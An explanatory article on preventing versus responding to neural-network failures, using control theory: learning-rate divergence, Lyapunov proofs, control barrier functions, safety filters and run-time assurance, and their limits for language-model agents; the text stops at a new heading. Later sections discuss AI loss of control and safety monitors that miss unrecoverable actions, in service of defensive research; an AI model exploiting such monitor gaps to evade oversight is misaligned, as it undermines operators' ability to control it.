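# Preventing Neural Network Failures in Advance versus Responding After They Happen

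## What is the difference between preventing a failure and responding to one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by working through examples. A large language model has many billions of them. Failures can occur during training, when a run breaks down before it produces a usable network, or afterwards, when a network that trained without problems deceives its users or gives them dangerous advice.

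Developers can deal with such failures in two broad ways. They can act beforehand to make a failure unlikely or impossible, which is called prevention, or ex-ante intervention. Or they can watch for failures and repair the damage after one occurs, which is called response, or post-hoc intervention. Operators of boilers and power stations face the same choice, and control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes in a desired condition, has precise terms for it.

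### How a network trains, and one way it fails

Training repeats a short cycle. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the system first makes predictions for a batch of examples, then compares each prediction with the correct answer. The difference is the loss. A second pass computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate, written η, scales the size of the adjustment.

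Developers save a copy of the weights from time to time, called a checkpoint, and returning to one later is called a rollback. After the main training, they usually fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Deployment is when people start to use the network.

A single weight can show how training fails. Let x be the distance of that weight from its best value, and let the loss be L = ½ · 10 · x². The curvature, 10, measures how sharply the loss bends upward on either side of the minimum. The gradient is 10x, so one step with learning rate η takes x to x − 10ηx, or (1 − 10η)x. The error shrinks toward zero only if the factor 1 − 10η is between −1 and 1, which for positive η means η below 0.2. For a general curvature S, the limit is 2/S. Above that limit, x changes sign at each step and grows exponentially, as *Understanding Optimization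 in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes.

Two runs both start at x = 0.01, where the loss is 0.0005. With η = 0.19 the multiplier is −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but lands a tenth closer each time. With η = 0.21 the multiplier is −1.1, and each jump lands a tenth further away. If an engineer has set an alarm to sound when the loss passes 0.05, a hundred times its starting value, it sounds at step 25 of the second run, when the loss rises from 0.0485 to 0.0587. But the growth factor of 1.1 could have been measured 24 steps earlier, after the first step took x from 0.01 to −0.011.

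This is instability in the strict sense, a condition in which small disturbances grow instead of dying out.

### Where on the timeline a measure acts

Most failures develop in stages. Developers design a system, and it runs normally for a while. Then a precursor may appear, which is a measurable sign that someone could act on. Later the system passes a point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the failure. After the failure happens, people can take seconds or months to detect it, and then they repair the damage if they can. Some failures have no precursor, and some are never detected.

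If the failure in the example is a loss above 0.05, the precursor appears at step 1, and the lead time (the time between warning and failure) is 24 steps. The point of no return depends on what the engineer can do. An engineer who can change η at any moment can still save the run just before step 25, but one who can change it only every tenth step must act by step 20.

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is a more consequential point of no return. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies design and training decisions that developers cannot revise after release, and it warns that monitoring is then limited because copies are hard to trace once they spread. Detecting a fault at that stage may help with the next model, but developers cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

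Three kinds of measure fit on this timeline. The first, standing prevention, applies from the design stage onward, whether or not anything is wrong. In the example, this means setting η to 0.19 or lower before the run begins, so that the growth never starts.

Triggered prevention acts before a failure, but only once a warning sign crosses a set value called the trigger threshold. For example, a rule might halve η whenever the error grows from one step to the next. In the second run, this rule would fire after step 1 and cut η to 0.105. That would change the multiplier to −0.05, and the next step would bring x down to 0.00055. A more cautious rule, which waits until the error has grown for three steps in a row in case the first increase was a fluke, would fire when the loss was about 0.0009, still less than 2% of the alarm level.

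The engineer responds at step 25, when x is about −0.108. Rolling back is possible, but if the last checkpoint is from step 20, its error is already 0.067, nearly seven times the starting error, and restarting from there with the same η leads to the same alarm five steps later. A rollback helps only if the engineer also changes whatever caused the problem. Without a rollback, cutting η to 0.19 returns the error to its starting size in 23 steps, so the run survives but has made no net progress after 48 steps.

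Responding to a failure is easy in this example. On this curve, any positive learning rate below 0.2 brings x back from any distance. The only hard limit is the largest number a computer can store, which the run would reach after roughly 950 steps in the common 32-bit format. Recovery isn't guaranteed in a real network, because the loss may have quite a different shape far from where the trouble started.

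How much warning the loss gives also depends partly on the starting point and the learning rate η. The alarm would have sounded at step 73 if the run had started at x = 0.0001, and at step 6 with the original start and η = 0.25. In every case, the growth factor can be measured after one step. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and lists lagging indicators and too little reaction time among the ways it can break. The level of the loss is a lagging indicator here. The growth factor is noisier in real training, where each step uses a fresh batch of examples and the loss rises and falls by chance, so an early trigger will sometimes raise a false alarm.

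Engineers set some controls beforehand, while other controls react to live measurements. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) calls these offline and online control, and separately distinguishes preventive, detective, corrective and directive controls. An online control may or may not be preventive. Halving η at step 1 and rolling back at step 25 are both online, but only the first prevents the failure.

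### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Writers on machine learning often use "post-hoc" to mean "after training", for methods that work on or around an existing network. In accounts of accidents, the same word means "after the failure". A method applied to a trained model before it fails is therefore post-hoc only in the first sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the similar term "post-training" for techniques that follow a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks, and most of that work happens before anything has gone wrong.

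One example of this difficulty is an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer from a language model and blocks dangerous ones before they reach the user. Developers add it after training, so it is post-hoc in the first sense. But if the failure is a user receiving instructions for a weapon, the filter prevents it. According to the same report, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before deployment could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The companies added these safeguards after the models had been trained but before the harm in question had happened.

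Responding to a failure can also involve training. An engineer who rolls back a run after a loss spike (a sudden jump in the loss) is responding to a failure in the middle of training. A developer who fine-tunes a deployed model again because it misbehaved is also responding to one, even though the fix changes the model's weights. Here, "post-hoc" always means after a failure, and "after-training" describes a measure taken after training but before any failure.

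Whether a measure counts as prevention therefore depends on which event one calls the failure. Someone who objects to the model writing weapon instructions, regardless of who reads them, would have to class the output filter as a response. This choice also determines which events a developer counts when judging whether the filter works.

### Acting on the cause or on the error

Control engineers draw a line that runs close to this one. A feedback controller measures the quantity it has to hold steady and corrects it after it deviates. A feedforward controller measures the disturbance and compensates before the disturbance reaches that quantity. (The term "feedforward network" in machine learning is unrelated; it refers to a network whose connections contain no loops.)

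The lecture slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* illustrate prevention and response with the water level in a boiler drum. The drum holds little liquid, so the level changes fast when another part of the plant suddenly draws more steam. A feedback controller adjusts the water supply after the level has changed, while a feedforward controller measures the steam flow and adjusts the supply as soon as that flow changes.

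W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, had drawn the distinction in more general terms in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches reacts to the threat and so prevents the disaster. A thermostat in a water bath cannot do this. If someone is about to plunge a cold flask into the bath, the thermostat gets no information until the water has begun to cool. Ashby called this second kind of regulator error-controlled and showed that it can never be perfect. The temperature is the thermostat's only source of information about disturbances, so the more constant it keeps the temperature, the less information it gets. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would have nothing to act on.

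*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) restates this in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary. Entropy cannot fall to zero under error control, but a regulator that gets its information directly from the cause of the disturbance can in principle remove all variation. The paper gives the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A thermometer in the cow's brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. The reflex triggered by cooling blood serves as a reserve. The paper concludes that error control is "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation".

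That verdict holds for a regulator with access to the cause and an adequate model of its effects, but both are often missing. The boiler slides note that many disturbances cannot be measured while a plant is running and that feedforward needs at least a crude model of the process. They add that feedback needs very little knowledge and corrects a deviation whatever its source. IEEE's *Feedforward systems* also states that the performance of feedforward depends entirely on the accuracy of the model or the measurement. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) identifies uncertainty as the reason engineers use feedback.

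In the quadratic example, setting η to 0.19 is considered safe because the curvature is believed to be 10. If the true curvature is 11, the limit drops to about 0.182 and the distance from the minimum grows by a factor of 1.09 at each step. Nothing in the fixed setting would reveal the mistake, but a monitor on the growth factor would catch it after one step, without an estimate of the curvature. An engineer who distrusts the estimate can instead leave a margin by choosing a smaller η, such as 0.1, which is safe for any curvature below 20. In a network with many weights, that margin slows learning in the directions where the loss is flatter.

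The second limit is timing. If a disturbance reaches the output sooner than the correction can, the ideal feedforward controller would have to act before the disturbance arrives. The slides show that such a controller is physically unrealizable, though approximations to it can still help. In the terms above, a measure that acts on a warning needs a lead time at least as long as its own delay.

Feedback can cause instability, which *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) lists first among its bad properties. Gradient descent is a feedback loop because it reads an error from the gradient and corrects in proportion to it, with the learning rate setting the strength of the correction. In the failing run, where η = 0.21, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) treats training methods as feedback loops and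 analyses them with a standard tool of control engineering, the characteristic equation z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0, where λ is a curvature and Q describes how the method combines past gradients. For plain gradient descent, Q is 1, so z = 1 − ηλ, which is the multiplier from the example.

Plants normally combine feedforward control, for disturbances that engineers can measure, with feedback control, to correct the model's errors. AI developers have moved toward a similar arrangement, which the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls defence-in-depth. It means placing safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage.

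Ashby also explained that the imperfect method is good enough when undesirable states lie along a scale, as many do. An animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and a regulator that reverses the process halfway keeps it alive, though not comfortable. In such cases, small errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones, so responding to a minor failure is also a way to prevent a major one. Similarly, rolling back a training run at a loss of 0.05 prevents its numbers from growing too large for the computer to store. This reasoning fails when there is no scale, and releasing a model's weights is close to that case because they are either public or not.

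### What real networks do near the limit

A real network, unlike the quadratic, has a different curvature in every direction, and all of them change during training. The relevant one is the largest, which researchers call the sharpness. Training can succeed even if the sharpness doesn't stay below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, a 2021 paper, reported that the sharpness tends to climb until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall over the long run.

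Cohen and colleagues follow one such run, an image-recognition network trained with η = 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The sharpness reaches this limit at about step 2,900. The weights begin to oscillate with growing swings, as in the example, and the loss rises. Then the sharpness drops below the limit and the swings shrink again. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains this using the change of curvature from place to place, which a quadratic leaves out. When the weights swing across a valley, the gradient on average also pushes them toward regions of lower sharpness. This push strengthens as the swings widen, until it ends the instability.

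In Ashby's terms, this is an error-controlled regulator that nobody designed. It acts only in response to the oscillation, and the temporary rise in the loss is the residual error that such a regulator cannot avoid.

A rule that cut the learning rate each time the sharpness crossed 2/η would interfere with many healthy runs. The benefit might not last either, because in the 2021 experiments the sharpness started to rise again immediately after a cut in the learning rate and stopped only at the new, higher limit. Other quantities may be better precursors. Lee and Lee trained small image classifiers with ten optimizers over a wide range of learning rates and found that the alignment between consecutive gradients broke down rapidly as the learning rate neared the edge of stability. However, they compared separate runs at different learning rates, so their results don't show whether this signal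 gives timely warning within a single run.

### Instability and harmful behaviour

Engineers and AI researchers use the word "stability" differently. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the engineering sense, which concerns how a system evolves over time, with a sense used in AI research, which concerns whether a model still works when its data change. Its definition of AI safety is broader than either and includes preventing harm and averting undesirable behaviour.

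A training run can be stable and still produce a harmful model. In the example, the weight settles at the minimum of the loss when η = 0.19, whatever that loss measures. If the training examples reward a model for writing malicious software, a smooth run will make it good at writing malicious software. A run that diverges wastes money and computing time, but it leaves no working model to misuse. Both kinds of failure can have precursors and triggers, and both can be prevented or responded to, but evidence that a method works against one kind is not evidence that it works against the other.

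The two also differ in what can be measured. On the quadratic, the boundary is a multiplier of size 1, which can be derived mathematically. Harmful behaviour has no such boundary, so somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and a person or program has to judge each case. Perrier combines both in a toy model where the weights follow noisy gradient steps and a behaviour score, such as the toxicity of the output, is a weighted sum of the weights plus noise. Standard control methods can then hold the score near a target. But the model assumes that the engineer already knows how each weight contributes to the score, which nobody knows for a language model with billions of weights.

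## How does control theory keep a system out of danger in advance?

Control engineers can often prove, before they switch a machine on, that it will stay out of danger. The proof is about the machine's state, the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. Some proofs show that the state returns to a desired point after a disturbance. Others show only that the state never enters a forbidden region, which is weaker but often enough for safety.

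### Proving that disturbances die out

The first kind of proof goes back to the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in until something disturbs it. It is Lyapunov stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close forever. In symbols, with the equilibrium at x = 0, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ ensures |x(t)| < ε at all later times t. If the system also converges to the equilibrium over time, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

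Checking this definition directly would mean following every possible motion. Lyapunov's method is instead to find one function, V(x), that is zero at the equilibrium, positive around it, and never increases as the system moves. The total energy of a marble rolling in a bowl behaves this way, because friction can only reduce it. If V's rate of change along the motion, written V̇, is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, the system also returns to it.

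Gradient descent on the one-weight loss with curvature 10 is a simple example. Because training moves in steps, V has to fall at each step, and V = x² works here. Each step multiplies V by (1 − 10η)², which is 0.81 when η = 0.19 and 1.21 when η = 0.21. This shows before training starts that η = 0.19 passes Lyapunov's test from any starting point.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mass on a spring, slowed by friction. Its displacement x₁ and velocity x₂ follow ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂. The function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² changes at the rate V̇ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative unless the mass is at rest in the middle. If V starts at or below 1, it therefore stays at or below 1, which keeps x₁ between −1 and 1. So if the spring would break at a displacement of 1, V can be used to prove both that the system is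 stable and that the spring never breaks when V starts at or below 1.

### Staying inside a safe set

The region where V is at most 1 is forward invariant, meaning a system that starts inside it never leaves. Engineers usually describe a safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. For the spring, h = 1 − V.

Forward invariance doesn't require the system to settle down. An aircraft in a holding pattern never comes to rest, but its loop can stay clear of every mountain.

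The safe set is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but it can't stop in time, so it is already outside the safe set. The method of proof can shrink the set further. A spring released at rest from a displacement of 0.95 would stay within its limits, but V starts at 1.08 there, so the proof does not cover it. Engineers call such a safe set conservative.

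An engineer who knows the safe set still has to keep the system inside it. By Nagumo's theorem, a set is forward invariant, under mild conditions, exactly when h is not decreasing at the boundary. This condition doesn't restrict the controller anywhere else, so the correction can come at the last instant and be abrupt. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that methods built on the boundary alone produce discontinuous control, which may chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Some earlier methods instead forbade h to decrease at all, so a vehicle could never move closer to an obstacle, even from a kilometre away.

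Ames and colleagues proposed a condition between the two. In its simplest form it is

ḣ(x) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the system approaches the boundary. In the worst permitted case ḣ equals −αh, and then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. If some available control satisfies the condition at every state, h is a control barrier function.

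Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 2 m from an obstacle and a computer commands its speed v directly. If d is the distance to the obstacle, then h = d − 2, and ḣ = −v when the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle. The condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 2). With α = 0.5 per second, the vehicle may approach at up to 4 m/s from 10 m away and 1 m/s from 4 m away, and it must stop at 2 m.

A safety filter applies this limit to whatever speed another controller proposes. In general, let the state change as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the system moves by itself and g describes the effect of the control u. The filter receives a proposed control u₀ and solves a small optimisation problem, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on building controllers from parts, states in this form:

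minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left side of the constraint is ḣ written out in full. The problem is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear. The solution is the safe control closest to the proposed one.

For the vehicle, the solution is the lower of the proposed speed and the limit. If the planner proposes 3 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the vehicle is 8 m from the obstacle, where the limit has fallen to 3 m/s. From there the filter slows it gradually. Two seconds later the vehicle is about 4.2 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.1 m/s.

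The engineer has to choose α. At 10 m away, the vehicle could approach at 16 m/s with α = 2, while α = 0.1 would limit it to 0.8 m/s. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a high value as less restrictive but more myopic, since it delays slowing until little room is left.

Ames and colleagues used the same kind of program to settle conflicts between safety and performance. Their adaptive cruise control has to hold a chosen speed and keep its distance from the car in front, but it cannot do both if that car is slower. They made the distance a hard constraint and the speed a soft one that the program can relax, so the car slows down to keep its distance.

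### When a backup has to take over

The vehicle in the example could change speed instantly, which no real car can do. A car moving at speed v with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 40 m. If the car is heading for a wall and cannot steer around it, 40 m is the point of no return at that speed. If the brakes take half a second to act after the decision, the car covers another 10 m, so the system has to trigger them 50 m from the wall. At 40 m/s, the same brakes and delay would require 180 m, so no fixed trigger distance suits every speed.

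The earlier filter would not work for this car. With α = 0.5, it allows 20 m/s until the car is 42 m from the obstacle. It then requires the speed to fall at α times v, or 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. Lowering α to 0.25 reduces this to 5 m/s², but the car must then start slowing 82 m away. The function h = d − 2 is a valid control barrier function for a vehicle with unlimited brakes, but for this car h must also depend on speed.

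Reachability analysis calculates the point of no return for more complicated systems. The engineer first defines the failure set, such as all states in which the car touches the wall. The analysis then finds every state from which the system cannot avoid entering that set, even under the best possible control. This larger set is called the backward reachable tube.

The calculation assigns each state a margin M(x), the smallest distance from failure that the system will ever reach under the best control and the worst disturbance. For the car, M = d − v²/(2b), which is 10 m at a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 50 m. If M is negative, even the best control cannot prevent failure under the worst disturbance. If a wet road might reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the calculation uses that value, and the point of no return at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to 50 m.

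A least-restrictive filter lets the ordinary controller run unchanged while M is positive. When M falls to zero, the filter switches to the manoeuvre that keeps the system farthest from failure. No filter with the same guarantee could restrict the ordinary controller less. However, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the safe manoeuvre often pushes the controls to their limits and that sudden switching makes the motion jittery.

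*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 people in a racing simulator with a last-resort filter, a smoother filter based on a barrier condition, or no filter. The smoother filter made driving safer than no filter did, without reducing the drivers' sense of control. Compared with the last-resort filter, it improved comfort and the sense of control and was at least as robust. However, a barrier function generally protects a smaller set of states than reachability analysis does, so it leaves the ordinary controller less freedom.

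Aircraft already use backups of this kind. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over the Arizona desert. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers considered a recovery a nuisance unless it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

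The F-16 system is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted mechanism supervises a complicated controller while it operates. The most common design, the Simplex architecture, is a form of triggered prevention. It has a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor that detects an approaching boundary, and a switch between the two controllers. In the F-16, the pilot was the primary controller.

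The monitor can check whether the current state is in a safe set that engineers worked out beforehand, or it can predict where the proposed action would lead and simulate the backup from that state. In the simulation, it accepts the action only if the backup could still bring the system to a known safe condition, such as standing still. If the backup finds no safe path at some later step, the system can follow the last safe path it found.

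Hobbs and colleagues argue that this arrangement suits neural networks because nobody has to prove anything about the primary controller. Verifying safety therefore gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat the verification when they replace it. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed.

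### A filter that reacts a fraction of a second late

The proof behind the least-restrictive filter assumes that the filter can act at the moment M reaches zero. But digital controllers act only at intervals, so a system can be outside the doomed set at one update and inside it at the next, when no control can keep it out of danger.

In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) measured how much this matters. A simulated robot car moved at a fixed 0.3 m/s through a 2 m by 5.6 m enclosure with four round obstacles. It could only steer, and a random disturbance of up to 0.03 m/s pushed it off course. The controller that drove it toward the goal deliberately ignored the obstacles, so that the car's safety depended entirely on the filter. Borquez also gave the filter an exact model and perfect knowledge of the car's position, to keep other errors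 out of the comparison.

The remedy was to enlarge the doomed set to include every state from which the car could enter the original set before the next update, under the worst possible steering and disturbance. The filter takes over at the edge of this larger set. Borquez ran 100 simulations for each combination of boundary and update interval.

| Time between updates | Safe runs out of 100, original boundary | Safe runs out of 100, expanded boundary | Median depth of collision, original | Median depth of collision, expanded |
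|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

With the original boundary, the car collided in at least 89% of runs, even with a filter that is provably correct in continuous time. The car travels only about 3 cm in 0.1 s, but that was enough to cause the collisions. Expanding the boundary reduced the collision rate to between 14% and 33%.

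These collisions remain even though the paper includes a proof that the expanded filter is safe. The proof shows that the car cannot jump into the doomed set while the ordinary controller is steering, and it assumes that the backup, once in charge, keeps the car out from then on. But the backup can also change its steering only at intervals, and its commands come from a calculation that assumed continuous updates. Borquez identifies this mismatch as the source of the remaining risk and suggests computing the safe set in discrete time from the start.

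Surprisingly, more runs were safe at the longer intervals. Borquez suggests this is probably because the expansion allows for a controller that steers toward the obstacles, while the real one only ignored them. This pessimistic assumption adds more spare margin as the interval gets longer, and the margin also covers some of the backup's errors.

The barrier filter in the earlier example has some slack of this kind because it slows the vehicle well before the boundary. If the vehicle holds each permitted speed for a time Δt, each interval multiplies the remaining gap, d − 2, by 1 − αΔt. With α = 0.5 and Δt = 0.4 s, the factor is 0.8 and the vehicle never crosses the boundary. An interval above 2 s makes the factor negative, and the vehicle overshoots the boundary, just as a weight overshoots its minimum when the learning rate is too high. With updates every 2.5 s, a vehicle that starts 10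 m from the obstacle at 4 m/s reaches it by the next update.

### Planning for faults and diagnosing them

Fault-tolerant control deals with cases where the machine itself breaks, and it has a passive and an active form. The passive form uses a single robust design made in advance. According to Jiang (2003), in *Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis*, the designer considers the faults when designing the controller, which then keeps a fixed structure. *Sliding Mode Control with Application to Fault-Tolerant Control* gives simplicity as the main advantage of the passive form, since it needs less software and hardware. The disadvantage is that this form covers only the faults that the designer specified beforehand.

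Active fault-tolerant control detects a fault while the machine is running, identifies which part has failed, and reconfigures the controller to suit the parts that still work. To detect faults, the system usually compares sensor readings with the values a model predicts and declares a fault when the difference passes a threshold.

Suppose the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s has brakes that might weaken from 5 to 4 m/s². A passive design always starts braking 50 m from the wall, so the car stops in time with weak brakes and 10 m early with good ones. If the brakes weaken further, to 3 m/s², the car hits the wall at 10 m/s because the design only allowed for weakening to 4 m/s².

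An active design brakes 40 m from the wall as long as the brakes are good. If the driver brakes lightly beforehand and the car slows by less than it should, the controller can infer that the brakes have weakened and start braking earlier, at 50 m if they can still deliver 4 m/s² or at 67 m if they can deliver only 3 m/s². But if the weakness first shows when the car brakes hard at 40 m, it is too late to stop in time, and with 4 m/s² of braking the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

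Unlike passive control, active control tries to prevent a crash by responding to the fault, so it needs enough time to act between the fault and the crash.

### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee in this section depends on a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues state that real systems deviate from their models and that a large deviation invalidates the guarantee. Small deviations do less harm. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. If the obstacle in the 2 m example drifts toward the vehicle at 0.2 m/s and the filter doesn't account for this motion, the gap settles at 1.6 m, as long as the vehicle can back away. The 0.4 m error is the drift speed divided by α.

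The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too long, the vehicle stops 1.5 m from the obstacle while the filter registers 2 m. Bad data can even make a backup dangerous. The designers of the F-16 system had to ensure that a failed navigation unit could not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, reports that gaps in state information are common. A camera image may show an object's shape but not its mass or friction, and a target position can become outdated while the robot is still computing how to reach it.

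The third requirement is control authority, meaning controls strong enough to do what the filter requires. The car that needed 10 m/s² of braking but could produce only 5 did not meet it.

A filter can cause harm even when the system obeys its safety constraint. Choi and colleagues showed this with a system of three variables, in which the control acts on x₂, x₂ drives x₁, and both drive x₃ through the equation ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃. An ordinary controller brought all three to their targets, whether a was −1 or 1. Choi and colleagues then added a barrier filter to keep x₁ from becoming negative. The system still reached its target when a was −1, but when a was 1, x₃ grew without limit even though x₁ stayed in its permitted range.

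When a is 1, x₃ grows unless something pushes it back down. The barrier condition limits how x₁ and x₂ can move, and once x₃ is positive, no control that satisfies the condition can stop its growth. The ordinary controller was already keeping x₁ from becoming negative. The filter intervened only because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition allows, and it destabilised a system that had been working. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter in such a case.

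They found a milder version in a pole balanced on a moving cart. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. Additional feedback stopped the drift when the barrier's rate constant was 10 but not when it was 2. In both systems, a second control input let the filter enforce the constraint and keep everything else bounded. The analysis assumes controls of unlimited strength, so real machines may be harder to protect than these results suggest.

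*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also examines unbounded motion, unwanted resting points and endless cycles. The vehicle in the 2 m example has an unwanted resting point if its destination is directly behind the obstacle. It stops 2 m from the obstacle and stays there, so it remains safe but never reaches its destination.

### Why a large neural network is a harder case

In these schemes, a neural network can be either the primary controller or the system that engineers want to keep in a safe set. When a network steers a car, it is the controller, and the filter needs a model of the car, not the network. Engineers have such a model. During training, the network is the system to be kept in the safe set, so engineers need a model of how its weights will move.

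The engineer has part of that model, because they can read every weight exactly and they wrote the update rule. But they do not know the shape of the loss beyond the current point, which determines the gradients at later steps.

The number of weights is another obstacle. Borquez computed the doomed set for the robot car, whose state has three numbers, on a grid of 101 by 281 by 181 points, or about 5.1 million points. A six-number state with 100 points per number would need a trillion points, and Borquez and colleagues had already judged grid methods unsuitable for a rocket with a state of that size. For a network with a billion weights, a grid with only two points per weight would have so many points that writing out the total would take about 300 million digits.

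Approximations can handle more state variables than grids can. For the rocket, Borquez and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the margin, which took about two hours on one graphics card. They then used sampling to bound its error with high confidence, which is a statistical assurance, not a proof for every state. Oh and colleagues cite learned filters that handle hundreds of state variables, still far fewer than billions.

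All three assumptions are hard to meet for a deployed language model. The system to protect includes the people who act on the model's answers, because harm happens to them, and nobody has equations for what they will do. The state includes their intentions, which the developer cannot measure. Control authority is limited because the developer cannot take back an answer that somebody has read. Someone would also first have to write down h, a function that measures how far any situation is from harm.

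Ullrich and colleagues want to bring control theory into AI safety, but they consider this transition notably harder than the earlier one from continuous to digital control. Control theory developed around explicit equations, while a trained network is an implicit description that an algorithm extracted from data. They also observe that most AI systems have been fixed mappings from input to output with no dynamics of their own, so terms like "stability" need new definitions before anyone can apply them to these systems.

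### The case for using control theory anyway

Ullrich and colleagues argue for a general approach because methods for analysing the safety of AI systems are mostly specific to one type of system or one application. Control engineers first defined properties such as stability and robustness in general terms, then worked them out for each field. Ullrich and colleagues propose doing the same for AI under the name "data control". They also point out that some learning systems already use filters from control engineering. However, their proposal is a research programme, and the general definitions do not by themselves provide a safe set for any particular network.

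*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents, which are language models that take actions such as buying goods or steering a vehicle, need the two things a least-restrictive filter provides. These are a monitor that predicts danger and a fallback that can return the system to safety. Most safeguards for such models block any text they classify as harmful. But the harm an agent does usually builds up over several actions, and blocking an action is not always safe. For example, a car approaching an obstacle at speed will crash if its driver simply refuses to steer.

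The researchers built such a filter from a small language model with about a billion weights. It read a written description of the situation and learned by trial and error in a simulator to estimate the margin M, the smallest distance from failure still achievable. In a driving test, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The best general model tested on the same task without extra training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. A filter with direct access to the true positions succeeded in 85.2%, so reading the scene from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

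In another comparison, the researchers trained a second monitor to recognise whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a separately trained recovery policy. The combination did not substantially improve on the unprotected agents. The monitor could detect a crash one step away but not an action that made a later crash inevitable, so it triggered when the agent had not yet crashed but had already left the safe set and could no longer recover.

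In a shopping task, the filter had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the same small model without the safety training succeeded with five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to say much about the method, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable model can sometimes find the safe actions without a filter.

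Pandya and colleagues carried over the structure of a safety filter but not its guarantee, because their margin is a learned estimate. That estimate was too optimistic, and the filter flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed. The method also needs a simulator that reliably reports failures and a definition of failure that stays fixed after training. Both conditions are met when failure is measured by distance from an obstacle or money left in a budget. For an agent that negotiates or gives medical advice, someone would first have to build the simulator, and the filter would reproduce any errors in it.

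## What can be built into a training run so that it does not diverge?

Developers cannot compute a safe set for a network with billions of weights, so they prevent divergence by limiting a few quantities that tend to grow before a run fails, such as the scores inside an attention layer. Most of these limits apply whether or not anything looks wrong.

### What a loss spike is

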